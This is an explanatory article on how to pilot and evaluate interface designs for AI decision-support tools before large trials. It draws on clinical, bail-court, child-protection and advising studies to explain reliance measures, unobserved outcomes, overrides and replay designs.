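# Testing how interface designs change people's decisions before a large trial of AI decision support

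## What a pilot of AI decision support is meant to find out

Decision support is software that gives information or a recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. A doctor may see an estimate of a patient's risk, a judge may see a score for a defendant, and a flight crew may see a warning about nearby traffic. The software can help only by improving that person's decisions. A pilot is a small study in which the makers of such a tool check whether it does this. They use the pilot to choose and improve the design and to plan the trial, a much larger study of the finished tool's effect on outcomes.

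An interface can present the same model output in many ways. The output can be a number or a sentence, appear before or after the doctor has formed a view, and interrupt the doctor's work or stay at the edge of the screen. A design variant is one of these versions, with the model unchanged.

In a hypothetical clinic, a model reads each patient's record and estimates the chance that the patient has undiagnosed diabetes. When the chance is high, the system flags the patient and suggests a blood sugar test. In one version of the interface, the suggestion opens as a pop-up over the record, and the doctor must order the test or dismiss the pop-up before continuing. In the other, a small icon lights up in the corner, and the suggestion appears only if the doctor clicks it.

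### From model output to outcome

*Assessing Technology Success and Failure Using Information Value Chain Theory* (Coiera, 2019) describes a chain of five steps: a user interacts with a system, receives information, changes a decision and alters the care, and the patient's outcome changes. Each step leads to the next only some of the time, so later steps happen less often. For example, doctors read a record far more often than the reading changes a decision. Invented figures for the clinic show how much can depend on the middle steps. Suppose doctors would have tested 10 of every 100 flagged patients without any alert.

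| Per 100 flagged patients | Icon | Pop-up |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who do have diabetes | 40 | 40 |
| Suggestions the doctor sees | 12 | 100 |
| Extra tests because of the alert | 1 | 25 |
| Extra diagnoses | 0.4 | 10 |
| Serious complications avoided later | 0.04 | 1 |

The last two rows assume that 40% of the extra patients tested have diabetes, like flagged patients overall, and that one early diagnosis in ten prevents a serious complication. The model is equally accurate in both columns. If its makers improved it so that 60 flagged patients in 100 had diabetes, and doctors behaved as before, the icon would yield 0.6 extra diagnoses instead of 0.4. Replacing the icon with the pop-up, with the model unchanged, yields 10. Coiera explains that in decision theory the value of information is the gain in expected utility (probability times benefit) from acting on it, so the value is zero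 when the information changes neither decisions nor outcomes. It can also be negative, if getting the information imposes a burden and no useful action follows. The pop-up imposes such a burden, since doctors dismiss it for 65 patients in every 100.

*Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that predicts whether a transplanted kidney will fail within a year. The trial randomised 76 patients with poorly working transplants to usual care, either alone or with the model's estimate in the electronic record, and measured whether doctors and patients discussed what treatment would follow if the transplant failed. The model ranked patients well. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a patient who lost the kidney above one who did not, was 0.923, though this is based on only ten losses. But 39% of patients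 in the group with the model recalled such a discussion, compared with 40% in the group without it.

The estimate was in a separate tab of the record, and no alert drew attention to a high risk. One doctor reported using it at every visit, and the rest reported using it in 30% of visits or fewer. The team had expected 10–15% of control patients to have the conversation, but 40% did, which left the trial with less statistical power than intended. A short live pilot could have revealed both the low use and the high control rate before the trial. It is still unclear whether an alert would have helped. The team had decided against one during development, partly because several doctors thought the score was irrelevant to their daily work.

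Even when people see the output, it may not change their decisions. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, gave 51 cancer doctors three written cases of advanced lung cancer. The doctors estimated how long each patient would live and said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care or discuss plans for the end of life. They then read a one-sentence forecast from a hypothetical algorithm and answered again. The share of accurate estimates rose by 20.9 percentage points from 54.9%. Recommendations for either step rose by about one percentage point, which is indistinguishable from no change.

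The wording of the prediction affected how accurate the doctors' estimates were. A forecast in months raised accuracy by 27.4 points, while a bare comparison with the doctor's other patients raised it by 2. The researchers had centred the forecast on the figure they used as the correct answer, so they mainly measured how far doctors shifted their estimates towards the number on the screen. Although their estimates shifted, the doctors did not change their decisions.

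### Three questions and the study that answers each

Reports on AI tools often confuse three questions: whether the model is accurate, whether the design changes decisions, and whether the changed decisions improve outcomes. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, attribute part of the disappointment with AI in healthcare to this confusion. Developers choose and judge models by scores such as the AUC, which measure only prediction. A tool helps patients only if it changes what clinicians do and those changes do good, and both are questions of cause and effect.

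A model's accuracy can be tested without a decision-maker, first on stored data and then on live data, and the sample can be enormous. *From scanner to scalpel*, a proposal for staged testing of AI in radiology and surgery, points out that a model may learn from millions of past observations and still have no evidence from live use.

A pilot should address the second question, partly because answering it takes far fewer patients. In the clinic, the pop-up raises the number of flagged patients who get tested from 10 in 100 to 35 in 100. A study needs about 40 flagged patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% significance level, ignoring the similarity between decisions by the same doctor. Suppose the pop-up also reduces the number of flagged patients who develop a serious complication from 4 in 100 to 3 in 100. Only a trial could detect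 that difference, because it would take about 5,300 patients in each group and years of waiting.

The record of medication alerts suggests that the makers cannot assume better decisions will lead to better outcomes. Of 13 randomised trials in the review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, eight found that alerts improved prescribing. Only three reported patient outcomes. Two of these found a benefit to patients, while the third, in which prescribing had improved, ended early because of unintended consequences. *The clinical adoption meta-model*, a framework for how health information systems fare after their introduction, lists more ordinary reasons why changed behaviour may bring no visible benefit. Outcomes may already be good, the effect may need longer to appear, or the behaviour may have no bearing on the outcome.

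A pilot can also show that a design changes decisions in the wrong direction. For example, doctors who get used to the pop-up might stop testing patients who do not trigger it. The makers should therefore write down before the pilot what change they want and in which cases. For the clinic, this might be more tests among flagged patients and no fewer among the rest.

### The stages in outline

Testing usually starts away from live decisions and moves towards them. In a replay, decision-makers work through past cases with only the information available at the time, and the researchers vary the display. In silent running, also known as shadow mode or a silent trial, the system processes live cases and logs its output without showing it to anyone. This tests accuracy on current cases. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* notes that it also tests whether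 the data arrive on time and whether the number of alerts would be workable. Silent running cannot test the effect of the display, because nobody sees the output. In a live pilot, decision-makers see the output and their real decisions may change. The trial comes last, usually with random assignment, and measures outcomes with a finished design.

Developers often go straight from checking the model to running the trial. Wyatt (2024), in *Improving the impact of AI in practice*, objects that this is a slow and expensive way to discover that doctors ignored the output, when a small change of wording might have led them to use it. Wyatt recommends testing the effect on simulated decisions first, by having users read a short case, answer a question about it, and answer again after seeing the AI's advice. Such a study can compare several formats and provides the figures needed to calculate the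 size of the trial. It does not need a working model, since the researchers can mock up the advice. The clinic could compare wordings for its pop-up in this way before anyone connects the software to patient records.

### Why a usability test is not enough

A usability test shows whether people can complete a task with a tool efficiently and to their satisfaction. Makers of decision support commonly run these tests, which are easy to mistake for pilots because they use the same screens and the same kind of participants.

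Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019), in *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, ran a pilot on almost the same choice that the invented clinic faces. Their alert recommended a standard drug for hospital patients with heart failure, and appeared either as a pop-up when the clinician began an order or as a link in a sidebar. Twelve clinicians worked through a made-up case with each version while thinking aloud. Many found the pop-up annoying and liked that the sidebar didn't interrupt their work, but seven of the twelve did not quickly notice the sidebar alert, and the researchers had to point it out. Some clinicians with overall responsibility for patients preferred the sidebar, while those working through a list of tasks generally preferred the pop-up.

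The test found a confusing button and a link that people overlook, which is useful to a designer. It could not show which version would get more patients onto the drug, or how often alerts would appear and clinicians would respond, because nobody was treating a patient and the researchers stepped in when the alert went unseen. *Interrupting providers with clinical decision support to improve care for heart failure* (Blecker, Austrian and colleagues, 2019) compared the versions in live use at the hospital. The pop-up, which had irritated people in the test, was associated with better care. However, clinicians responded to only 1.7% of the pop-ups, and half of all hospital stays set off 14 or more, so the researchers questioned whether the benefit was worth the burden.

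### Early clinical evaluation and DECIDE-AI

Medicine recognises small live studies of this kind as a stage between testing a model on stored data and testing a tool in a large comparative study. In *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) compare this stage to phases 1 and 2 of drug development, which come before the large efficacy trials of phase 3. They set out DECIDE-AI, a checklist of 17 AI-specific and 10 general items that such studies should report. Two rounds of surveys and a consensus meeting, involving 151 experts from 18 countries, produced the checklist. Separate guidelines cover the plan of a large AI trial (SPIRIT-AI) and the report of its results (CONSORT-AI).

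DECIDE-AI applies only to live evaluation, where the supported decisions affect patients, so it doesn't cover replay or silent running. There seems to be no comparable guideline for silent running. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a worldwide review that found no clear guidance for these studies and wide variation in how researchers conduct them.

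Under the guideline, a live-stage study should provide evidence on the system's usefulness at small scale, its safety, how people work with it, and whether it is ready for a larger trial. A comparison group is optional because, according to Vasey and colleagues, early studies are usually too small for firm conclusions about efficacy when both patients and users vary, although a comparison can still help in planning the trial. This reasoning applies to effects on health, but a large change in what doctors order may show up in far fewer cases, as the clinic's arithmetic suggests. A pilot meant to choose between two designs also has to compare them in some way.

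The experts disagreed on whether makers may alter the tool during the study. Changes partway through a large trial can make the results impossible to interpret. In an early study, the guideline accepts repeated redesign if the researchers do it safely and report it openly, so that an improved version goes into the trial and stays unchanged there. The experts left out any item on users' trust in the system because there is no accepted way to measure it. They also warned that a study can follow the checklist and still be unsound, because the checklist covers only what researchers report.

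*Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* describes a study of a machine-learning tool for opioid risk that will assess feasibility and produce first estimates of effect for a later, larger randomised trial. The study has no parallel control group and compares the periods before and after the tool's introduction.

### The criticism of laboratory studies

Much of the research on how people respond to AI advice comes from laboratory experiments on reliance. Researchers show participants a case and a recommendation and record whether they follow it, often to see whether they accept good advice and reject bad advice. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that this set-up has become a trap for clinical tools. They use TRAP as an acronym for trust, reliance, acceptance, and performance on the AI's own task.

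They object partly to what the experiments measure. Most record agreement as a yes or a no. A doctor in the invented clinic might skip the blood sugar test but, because of the alert, book the patient for a full check the following week, and a yes-or-no measure would score this as a rejection. The experiments also tend to cover only the part of the job that the model performs. Several have found that wrong AI diagnoses mislead clinicians, but Sivaraman and colleagues reply that in practice a wrong suggestion may still prompt a further test or an early follow-up that helps the patient. Some benefits are also separate from the decision, such as when clinicians use an AI explanation to justify a choice to colleagues.

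They also point out that in the usual experiment the recommendation appears at a set moment and participants are asked to consider it, while in a working clinic it may appear after the doctor has already placed the order. This point bears most directly on design, because the difference between the icon and the pop-up lies in whether a busy doctor notices the suggestion. The usual experiment could not detect that difference, since every participant is directed to the suggestion.

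*Over-Relying on Reliance* is a position paper, and it does not measure how often laboratory results fail to hold in real use. Reviews of the field do support the concern about realism. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) examined 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found that 20 used novices and 7 used a simulated AI. An earlier survey, *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), listed tasks such as prescribing medicine for aliens and counting jellybeans. Such tasks give researchers control and let anyone take part, but Lai and colleagues caution that the results may not hold for real applications.

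Sivaraman and colleagues would keep measures of reliance, but they ask researchers to decide first which behaviour matters and then build the most realistic setting in which it can occur. For example, radiologists could write their diagnosis as free text, as they would for a real patient, with no button for accepting the AI's. A replay for the clinic could follow the same advice. The doctor would work through a whole visit in a copy of the record system, with the icon or the pop-up present but nobody pointing it out, and the researchers would then check which tests the doctor had ordered.

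## How a change in decisions is defined and measured

Before a pilot can show that a design improves decisions, someone has to define an improvement. This definition, called the intended direction, must specify exactly what to count. The invented clinic's aim of more tests among flagged patients and no fewer among the rest doesn't yet specify which patients and tests count. It might include only adults who have had no blood sugar test in the past year, and only tests that doctors order within seven days.

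The people responsible for the decisions should choose which direction of change is desirable, because the choice involves weighing harms against benefits. In a clinic, doctors and patients are better placed than a designer to say how many needless tests are worth one early diagnosis. In courts, the law partly determines the choice. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) noted in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that Arizona directed judges to consider both the risk that a defendant would miss a court date and the risk of a new crime, while New York's statute dealt only with the first. A display that made judges stricter with people likely to reoffend could therefore be consistent with the law in Arizona but not in New York.

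If a design's makers decided only after seeing the results whether more or less testing counted as an improvement, they could present a rise as better detection or a fall as less waste. Pilots also record many measures. If a design has no effect and its makers test 20 unrelated measures at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have changed.

### The objection that this is steering

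A team seems to be steering doctors if it decides how their decisions should change and then adjusts a screen until they change that way. The doctors still make the final decisions, but the team chose the screen for its effect on those decisions.

The usual reply is that every display influences decisions, even when nobody intended to push them in a particular direction. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes*, Green and Chen (2021) report an experiment that supports this. The 2,140 participants, who were members of the public, acted either as judges deciding whether to detain defendants before trial or as officials deciding on government loans for home improvements. Some saw a model's estimate of the risk, without a recommendation, and others did not.

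The risk estimate could affect decisions by changing how risky a person seemed or how much that risk counted. To separate these effects, Green and Chen needed to know how risky each person seemed to participants. Asking the participants who made decisions would have drawn their attention to risk, so a quarter of participants only predicted risk and the rest only made decisions. Green and Chen used the average prediction for each defendant or applicant as the perceived risk.

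In the loan task, the estimate made predictions more accurate and cut the average predicted chance of default from 38.5% to 24.3%. The lower predicted risk should have reduced rejections, but they stayed roughly level, at 22.1% without the estimate and 23.1% with it, because participants who saw the estimate were more cautious. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of rejection without the estimate and 18.8% with it. In Green and Chen's simulations, the extra caution alone raised rejections by 8.3 percentage points. In the bail task, the estimate made participants more sensitive to differences in risk, which widened the simulated gap in detention between Black and white defendants by 1.9 percentage points.

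Nobody had intended these shifts, and the participants did not seem to notice them. Those who had seen the estimate even expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. The participants were not judges or loan officers, so the effects may differ in size in real courts and agencies. Still, showing people a numerical estimate without advice changed the policy they applied. Green and Chen warn that such a shift in government decisions would escape democratic deliberation and oversight.

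Writing down the intended direction of change lets other people dispute it, but does not make every direction acceptable. A firm that sells blood sugar tests could also write down "more tests" as its direction. This objection is much weaker when the people accountable for the decisions have set the direction, users know about it and can easily decline the advice, and the makers aim for correct decisions rather than agreement with the system.

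### Measures of how people use advice

Three variables can describe most studies of decision support. Z is 1 if the decision-maker is shown the system's output and 0 if it is hidden, D is the decision, and Y is the outcome. In a comparison of two designs, Z can stand for the design instead. The common measures of reliance are all fractions, and they differ mainly in which cases they exclude.

| Measure | Formula |
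|---|---|
| Take rate | cases in which the person adopts the suggestion ÷ all eligible cases |
| Override rate | cases in which the person sees a recommendation and decides otherwise ÷ cases in which the person sees one |
| Switch rate | cases in which the person moves from disagreement to agreement with the advice ÷ cases of initial disagreement |
| Weight of advice | size of (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ size of (advice − first estimate) |
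| Over-reliance | wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice |
| Under-reliance | right advice rejected ÷ all right advice |
| Relative AI reliance | wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers met by right advice |
| Relative self-reliance | right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers met by wrong advice |

A team running a live pilot can compute the take rate and the override rate from its logs, but both are easy to misread. With the pop-up, the clinic's doctors test 35 of every 100 flagged patients, but reading this as a take rate of 35% ignores that they would have tested 10 of those patients anyway. The pop-up's effect is the share tested when Z = 1 minus the share tested when Z = 0, or 25 points. With the icon, doctors leave 89 of every 100 flagged patients untested, but they see the suggestion for only 12 in 100. Most of the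 89 are therefore missed suggestions, and counting them as overrides would lead the designers to work on the wrong problem.

The measured rate also depends on when a team counts decisions. A doctor may dismiss a warning and act on it ten minutes later, so some teams count at the end of the visit. The "left in red" rate, for example, is the share of visits that end with the tool's most serious warning still showing. Any of these rates can change as people get used to a tool.

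The switch rate and the weight of advice require people to give a first answer before they see the advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected one. Doctors at work seldom record a first answer, and asking for one may change the decision, so these measures suit replays better than live pilots.

The weight of advice applies to numerical estimates. If a doctor expects a patient to live 12 months, reads a forecast of 6 and settles on 9, the weight is 0.5 because the doctor has moved halfway to the forecast. It is 0 for a doctor who ignores the forecast and 1 for a doctor who adopts it. Because the formula uses only the size of each difference, a doctor who reacts against the forecast and moves from 12 months to 15 also scores 0.5. Keeping the signs would give this doctor −0.5 and so distinguish the two cases. The weight can also be high when no decision changes,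 as with the cancer doctors in the study by Parikh and colleagues.

The last four measures in the table depend on whether the advice was right. Over-reliance and under-reliance use only the final decision, so they count a doctor who would have ordered the test anyway as relying on the advice to order it. The two relative measures, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoid this by leaving out every case in which the first answer and the advice agreed. For example, if doctors start with the wrong answer in 50 cases where the advice is right, and correct 30 of them, their relative AI reliance is 60%.

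Researchers have not settled on one set of definitions. About half of the 22 studies used the relative measures. Raees and Papangelis themselves give a formula for over-reliance that differs from the one in the table: right first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the advice, divided by all cases of initial disagreement. A percentage for over-reliance therefore means little unless the study states its denominator. (Their printed formulas for the weight of advice and relative self-reliance contain slips, which the table corrects.)

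### How agreement can rise while decisions get worse

Suppose a system advises on 1,000 yes-or-no cases and is right in 700 of them. Under design A, people follow 60% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice. Under design B, they follow 70% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. Because there are only two possible answers, anyone who rejects wrong advice decides correctly.

| | Design A | Design B |
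|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 700) | 420 | 490 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 300) | 90 | 180 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 300) | 210 | 120 |
| Agreement with the system | 510 (51%) | 670 (67%) |
| Correct decisions | 630 (63%) | 610 (61%) |

B raises agreement with the advice by 16 points but reduces the number of correct decisions by 20, because it gains 70 where the advice is right and loses 90 where it is wrong. A team that measured only the take rate would still choose B.

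The ranking depends on the accuracy of the model. If q is the share of advice that is right, r the share of right advice that people follow and w the share of wrong advice that they follow, then

share of correct decisions = q × r + (1 − q) × (1 − w).

Moving from A to B adds 0.10 × q and subtracts 0.30 × (1 − q), so B is better when the advice is right in more than 75% of cases. At 80%, B gives 64% correct decisions and A gives 62%. Researchers who run a pilot on unusually easy cases could therefore choose the wrong design for the clinic, even if people responded to the advice in the same way in both places.

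The example also leaves out how people decide without the system. Both designs improve accuracy if people are right in 60% of cases on their own, but reduce it if they are right in 65%. Finding out which is true requires cases with Z = 0. Someone who always followed the system would be right in 70% of cases, more than with either design, but would repeat all of its errors.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the advice, and treats the ability to tell good advice from bad as a separate matter. It measures the losses associated with each by comparing people's results with what a perfectly rational decision-maker would achieve on the same task. In the example, B increases reliance from 51% to 67%, but the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong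 advice shrinks from 30 percentage points to 10.

Real designs show similar trade-offs. In an experiment, *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared a system that stated its recommendation with two that gave less direct support, as an "analyzer" or a "devil's advocate". The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. The plain recommendation had the opposite effect. A single agreement rate would have shown only that people followed the devil's advocate less. Over-reliance and under-reliance need to be measured separately for experts as much as for novices, since bad AI predictions tend to make experts perform worse too, according to *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary by researchers who study safety-critical work.

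### Judging decisions when part of the outcome is unseen

The worked example assumes that somebody knows the right answer. In live use, the decision often prevents anyone from learning it. If the doctor does not order the test, nobody learns whether the patient has diabetes. If a judge demands cash bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved outside. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

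One option is blinded expert review, in which reviewers read each record as it stood at the moment of decision and judge whether a test was warranted. The researchers first remove the system's output, any sign of which design the doctor used, and everything that happened later. Otherwise, a reviewer who dislikes pop-ups might mark down decisions made with them, and one who knew that the patient had diabetes would judge a missed test more harshly. At least two reviewers should judge each case separately so that the researchers can measure how often they disagree, because frequent disagreement would hide small differences between designs.

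Expert review is quick and needs no patient follow-up. But reviewers know only what is in the record, so a doctor who skipped a test because the patient had just had it elsewhere may look careless. The method also measures agreement with experts, who may make the same mistakes as the doctors.

Random assignment makes it possible to compare decisions without relying on anyone's opinion. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues developed this method in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), using an experiment in the courts of Dane County, Wisconsin, that Imai and colleagues first analysed in 2020. At a first hearing, the judge either released the defendant on a "signature bond", a signed promise to return, or demanded cash bail. A risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment scored each defendant from criminal history and age, and the scores led to a recommendation of one or the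 other. Court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. The assignment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. A missed risk is a signature bond for someone who then commits a new offence (D = 0, Y(0) = 1). Needless bail is cash bail for someone who would not have committed a new offence on a signature bond (D = 1, Y(0) = 0). Here D is the judge's decision, with 0 for a signature bond and 1 for cash bail. Y(0) is whether the defendant would commit a new offence after a signature bond, whatever the judge actually decided, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

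Researchers can count missed risks directly, but they cannot see needless bail in either group. They can still work out how much it changed. Random assignment makes the share of defendants who would behave well on a signature bond the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of these defendants either got a signature bond, and is visible in the data, or got needless bail. If the visible share is two points higher when the judge sees the score, needless bail must be two points lower:

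change in needless bail = −(change in the share who get a signature bond and stay out of trouble).

(The published article prints this step with the wrong sign, while the preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), has it right.)

The counts that Imai and colleagues published for new offences show how this works.

| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new offence | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
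| Signature bond, no new offence | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Missed risks fell by 1.1 points and needless bail by 0.7, so total errors fell by about 1.7 points. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. A 95% interval calculated from these raw counts runs from about 9 points fewer errors to 5.5 points more, so a moderate benefit and a moderate harm are both possible. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjust for the defendants' characteristics, report that the judge's error rate did not change. They present the result as an illustration because it uses interim data.

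The score affected the judge's decisions. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% after seeing it, a rise of 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0. Yet the judge demanded cash bail in about a quarter of cases in both groups. Researchers running a pilot would have concluded that the score had no effect if they had tracked only the bail rate, and might have declared it a success if they had tracked only agreement. The score changed which defendants had to pay but did not detectably improve accuracy.

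Adding up errors treats the two kinds as equally bad, but a court may not. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore also calculate a weighted total, missed risks + ℓ × needless bail, where ℓ is how bad one needless bail is relative to one missed risk. The people who set the intended direction should choose ℓ, preferably before the pilot, because it can change which system looks best. In slides for a 2025 talk under the same title, Imai (2025) shows that judges deciding alone are preferable to the score deciding alone when needless bail is weighted heavily, since the score recommends cash bail more readily than judges do. He also reports that showing the score was useful only when its recommendation was extreme, which suggests a design that hides the score in the middle range.

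The method relies on a few assumptions, most of which experimenters can meet by design. Whether the judge sees the score must be decided at random, and both outcomes must be possible in every case. The defendant must not know whether the judge saw it, so that the score can affect the defendant's behaviour only through the decision. A judge who told a defendant what the score predicted would break this condition. Seeing the score in one case must also not affect the judge's decisions in others. This is harder to guarantee, because judges may apply what they learn from the scores to cases without one. The researchers kept only each person's first case, which removes carry-over between hearings for the same defendant, and Imai and colleagues' checks found no sign of carry-over more widely.

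The method also judges decisions only by what would follow a signature bond, so it counts cash bail as correct for a defendant who would have offended either way, even though the bail prevented nothing. Imai and colleagues had tried to separate such defendants from those whom bail would stop from offending, but this required stronger assumptions. In their 2020 analysis, they found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, though it may have made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky.

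### What an override means

Overriding a system's recommendation can be a mistake, but it can also correct the system's error, which is a reason to keep a person in charge. At a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical glitch caused the system to show wrong scores for some cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the glitch, so they must have used other information about the family. A team trying to reduce overrides would have made these decisions worse.

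In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied performed worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm and seemed to make better use of information that it lacked. Because no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, the researchers relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges who differ in how often they release people. An average override rate, or even an average quality of overrides, would have hidden the judges who beat the algorithm, so a pilot with enough cases per person should report results for each decision-maker.

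The hotline staff and the best judges appear to have had knowledge that the system lacked. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, looked for such knowledge in a randomised trial of college advising at Georgia State University. Students in the treatment group had specially trained advisors, who could see an algorithm's rating of each student's academic risk. The programme raised six-year graduation by 7%, although the wider trial found no significant benefit at any of the other ten institutions. The advisors logged what they did at each meeting, choosing from a list of 20 actions, such as recommending a schedule or sending the student to career counselling.

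Schechtman and colleagues paired students whose administrative records were nearly identical, so that no algorithm using those records could tell them apart. They then randomly swapped the advisors' actions within pairs many times. If the real actions tracked students' later results better than the swapped ones did, the advisors might have been using something outside the records. Five of the 20 actions passed this test, and they made up 67% of everything the advisors did. In one plausible example from the notes, an advisor learned that a student could not walk far because of a medical condition, and built a timetable with classrooms close together.

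Passing the test is necessary for this kind of expertise but does not prove it. An action also passes if it affects results without any special knowledge behind it, or if the students who ask for a schedule are those who plan to stay. Three of the five actions were associated with worse results. They may have harmed students, or the advisors may have spotted trouble early and given those students more help. Schechtman and colleagues used the advisors' written comments to choose between such explanations, and found that advisors often acted on personal circumstances, money problems and career goals.

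They could not determine how often the advisors had overridden the algorithm because the historical risk ratings were unavailable. A pilot can avoid this gap by storing each decision with the exact output the person saw and a short reason for any departure from it.

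## Replayed cases and silent running

Researchers who run a replay know exactly what each person saw, because they prepared every screen. They can also show the same case to many people, using different designs, which a working clinic cannot do. The invented clinic could compare its icon with its pop-up this way without affecting any patient.

### Building a replay

The researchers first choose past visits. A random sample would have the natural mix of patients, but if the model flags one patient in 20, a doctor working through 40 visits would see only about two flagged patients. The researchers can add flagged visits, as long as they correct for the changed mix afterwards. The correction can change the conclusion. Suppose the pop-up adds 25 tests per 100 flagged patients, while doctors who have come to rely on it order one fewer test per 100 unflagged patients. In a replay with equal numbers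 of flagged and unflagged patients, testing rises by 12 per 100 patients. At the clinic, where the model flags one patient in 20, it would rise by only 0.3 per 100.

Researchers should choose visits based on what the record contained at the time. If they picked visits because the patient later turned out to have diabetes, participants would soon learn that the right answer is usually to test.

The researchers then cut each record at the moment of decision and remove everything that came later, including the original doctor's order, the test result and any letter that mentions the diagnosis. Deleting entries with later dates is not always enough, because some databases overwrite old values. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in a model built to predict which tenants facing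 eviction in Allegheny County would become homeless. An early version relied heavily on whether a tenant's age was recorded or estimated. One data source updated people's ages when they used certain social services, so a recorded age could mean that the tenant had used those services after the prediction date. A doctor in a replay could pick up a similar clue from a list of diagnoses that was corrected later. The decision-support model must also use only the cut record, and must not have been trained on the same patients.

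If time pressure affects the decision, the replay has to reproduce that pressure. A doctor who can study a record for half an hour will probably notice an icon that they would miss in a ten-minute visit.

Next, the researchers assign the designs at random. With 20 doctors and 40 visits, they could use this plan:

| | Visits 1–20 | Visits 21–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors 1–10 | Icon | Pop-up |
| Doctors 11–20 | Pop-up | Icon |

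Doctors and visits are randomly assigned to groups. Every doctor uses both designs and every visit appears with both, but no doctor sees the same visit twice. Doctors finish their visits with one design before starting the other, because a pop-up in one visit might prompt them to look for the icon in the next. Half the doctors in each row start with the pop-up. Adding a block of visits without alerts would show whether either design is better than no alert.

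Finally, the researchers score the decisions against the intended direction they wrote down beforehand. Past cases help because later records may show who had diabetes. But the records show this mainly for patients who were tested, so experts still have to judge many of the others.

### Differences among people and among cases

If half the visits in the plan concern flagged patients, the replay yields 400 decisions about them, 20 from each doctor. These decisions are not independent, because some doctors test nearly everyone and some patients would be tested by nearly any doctor. The plan cancels out these differences because each doctor and each visit appears equally often with both designs. It does not cancel out differences in how people respond to the design. For example, one doctor may dismiss every pop-up, and one patient's alert may be so clearly wrong that every doctor dismisses it.

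For a balanced plan like this one, the uncertainty has three parts:

variance of the estimated effect = d² ÷ doctors + c² ÷ cases + 4s² ÷ decisions.

Here d is the standard deviation of the design's effect across doctors, c is its standard deviation across cases, and s² is the remaining variance in a single decision. If d is 15 percentage points, c is 20 points and s² is 0.2, the 95% interval extends about 14 points either side of the estimate. An analysis that treated all the decisions as independent would leave out the first two terms and give an interval of 9 points either side.

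Recruiting 100 doctors would narrow the interval to about 10 points either side. Adding more doctors would never bring it below about 9, because they would all judge the same 20 flagged patients. Researchers who want a result that holds for other patients need more cases.

A mixed-effects model, the usual tool for such data, estimates the design's average effect and the variation around it. In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) used one to study nearly three million mammogram readings in Norway, and allowed performance to vary between radiologists. A replay also needs a term that allows for variation between cases, since many people judge each one. Backmann and colleagues were studying whether performance depends on an image's position in a batch. Position might matter in a replay too, which is a reason to shuffle the cases.

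### Storms in displaced real time

Weather forecasters have some of the most realistic replays. The Hazardous Weather Testbed in Norman, Oklahoma, is a joint project of the US National Weather Service and the National Severe Storms Laboratory. The testbed's *A Timeline of HWT @ NSSL* explains the origin of its warning programme. Between 2003 and 2005, researchers took new radar tools to working forecast offices, but forecasters often struggled to evaluate them while lives were at stake. The programme instead imitates a forecast office, and its experiments can use live or archived storms from anywhere in the country. *The Experimental Warning Program of NOAA's Hazardous Weather Testbed* (2021) reports that the first decade covered 15 experiment topics and involved more than 400 forecasters. Some experiments were "data-denial" studies, which compare work with and without a particular data source.

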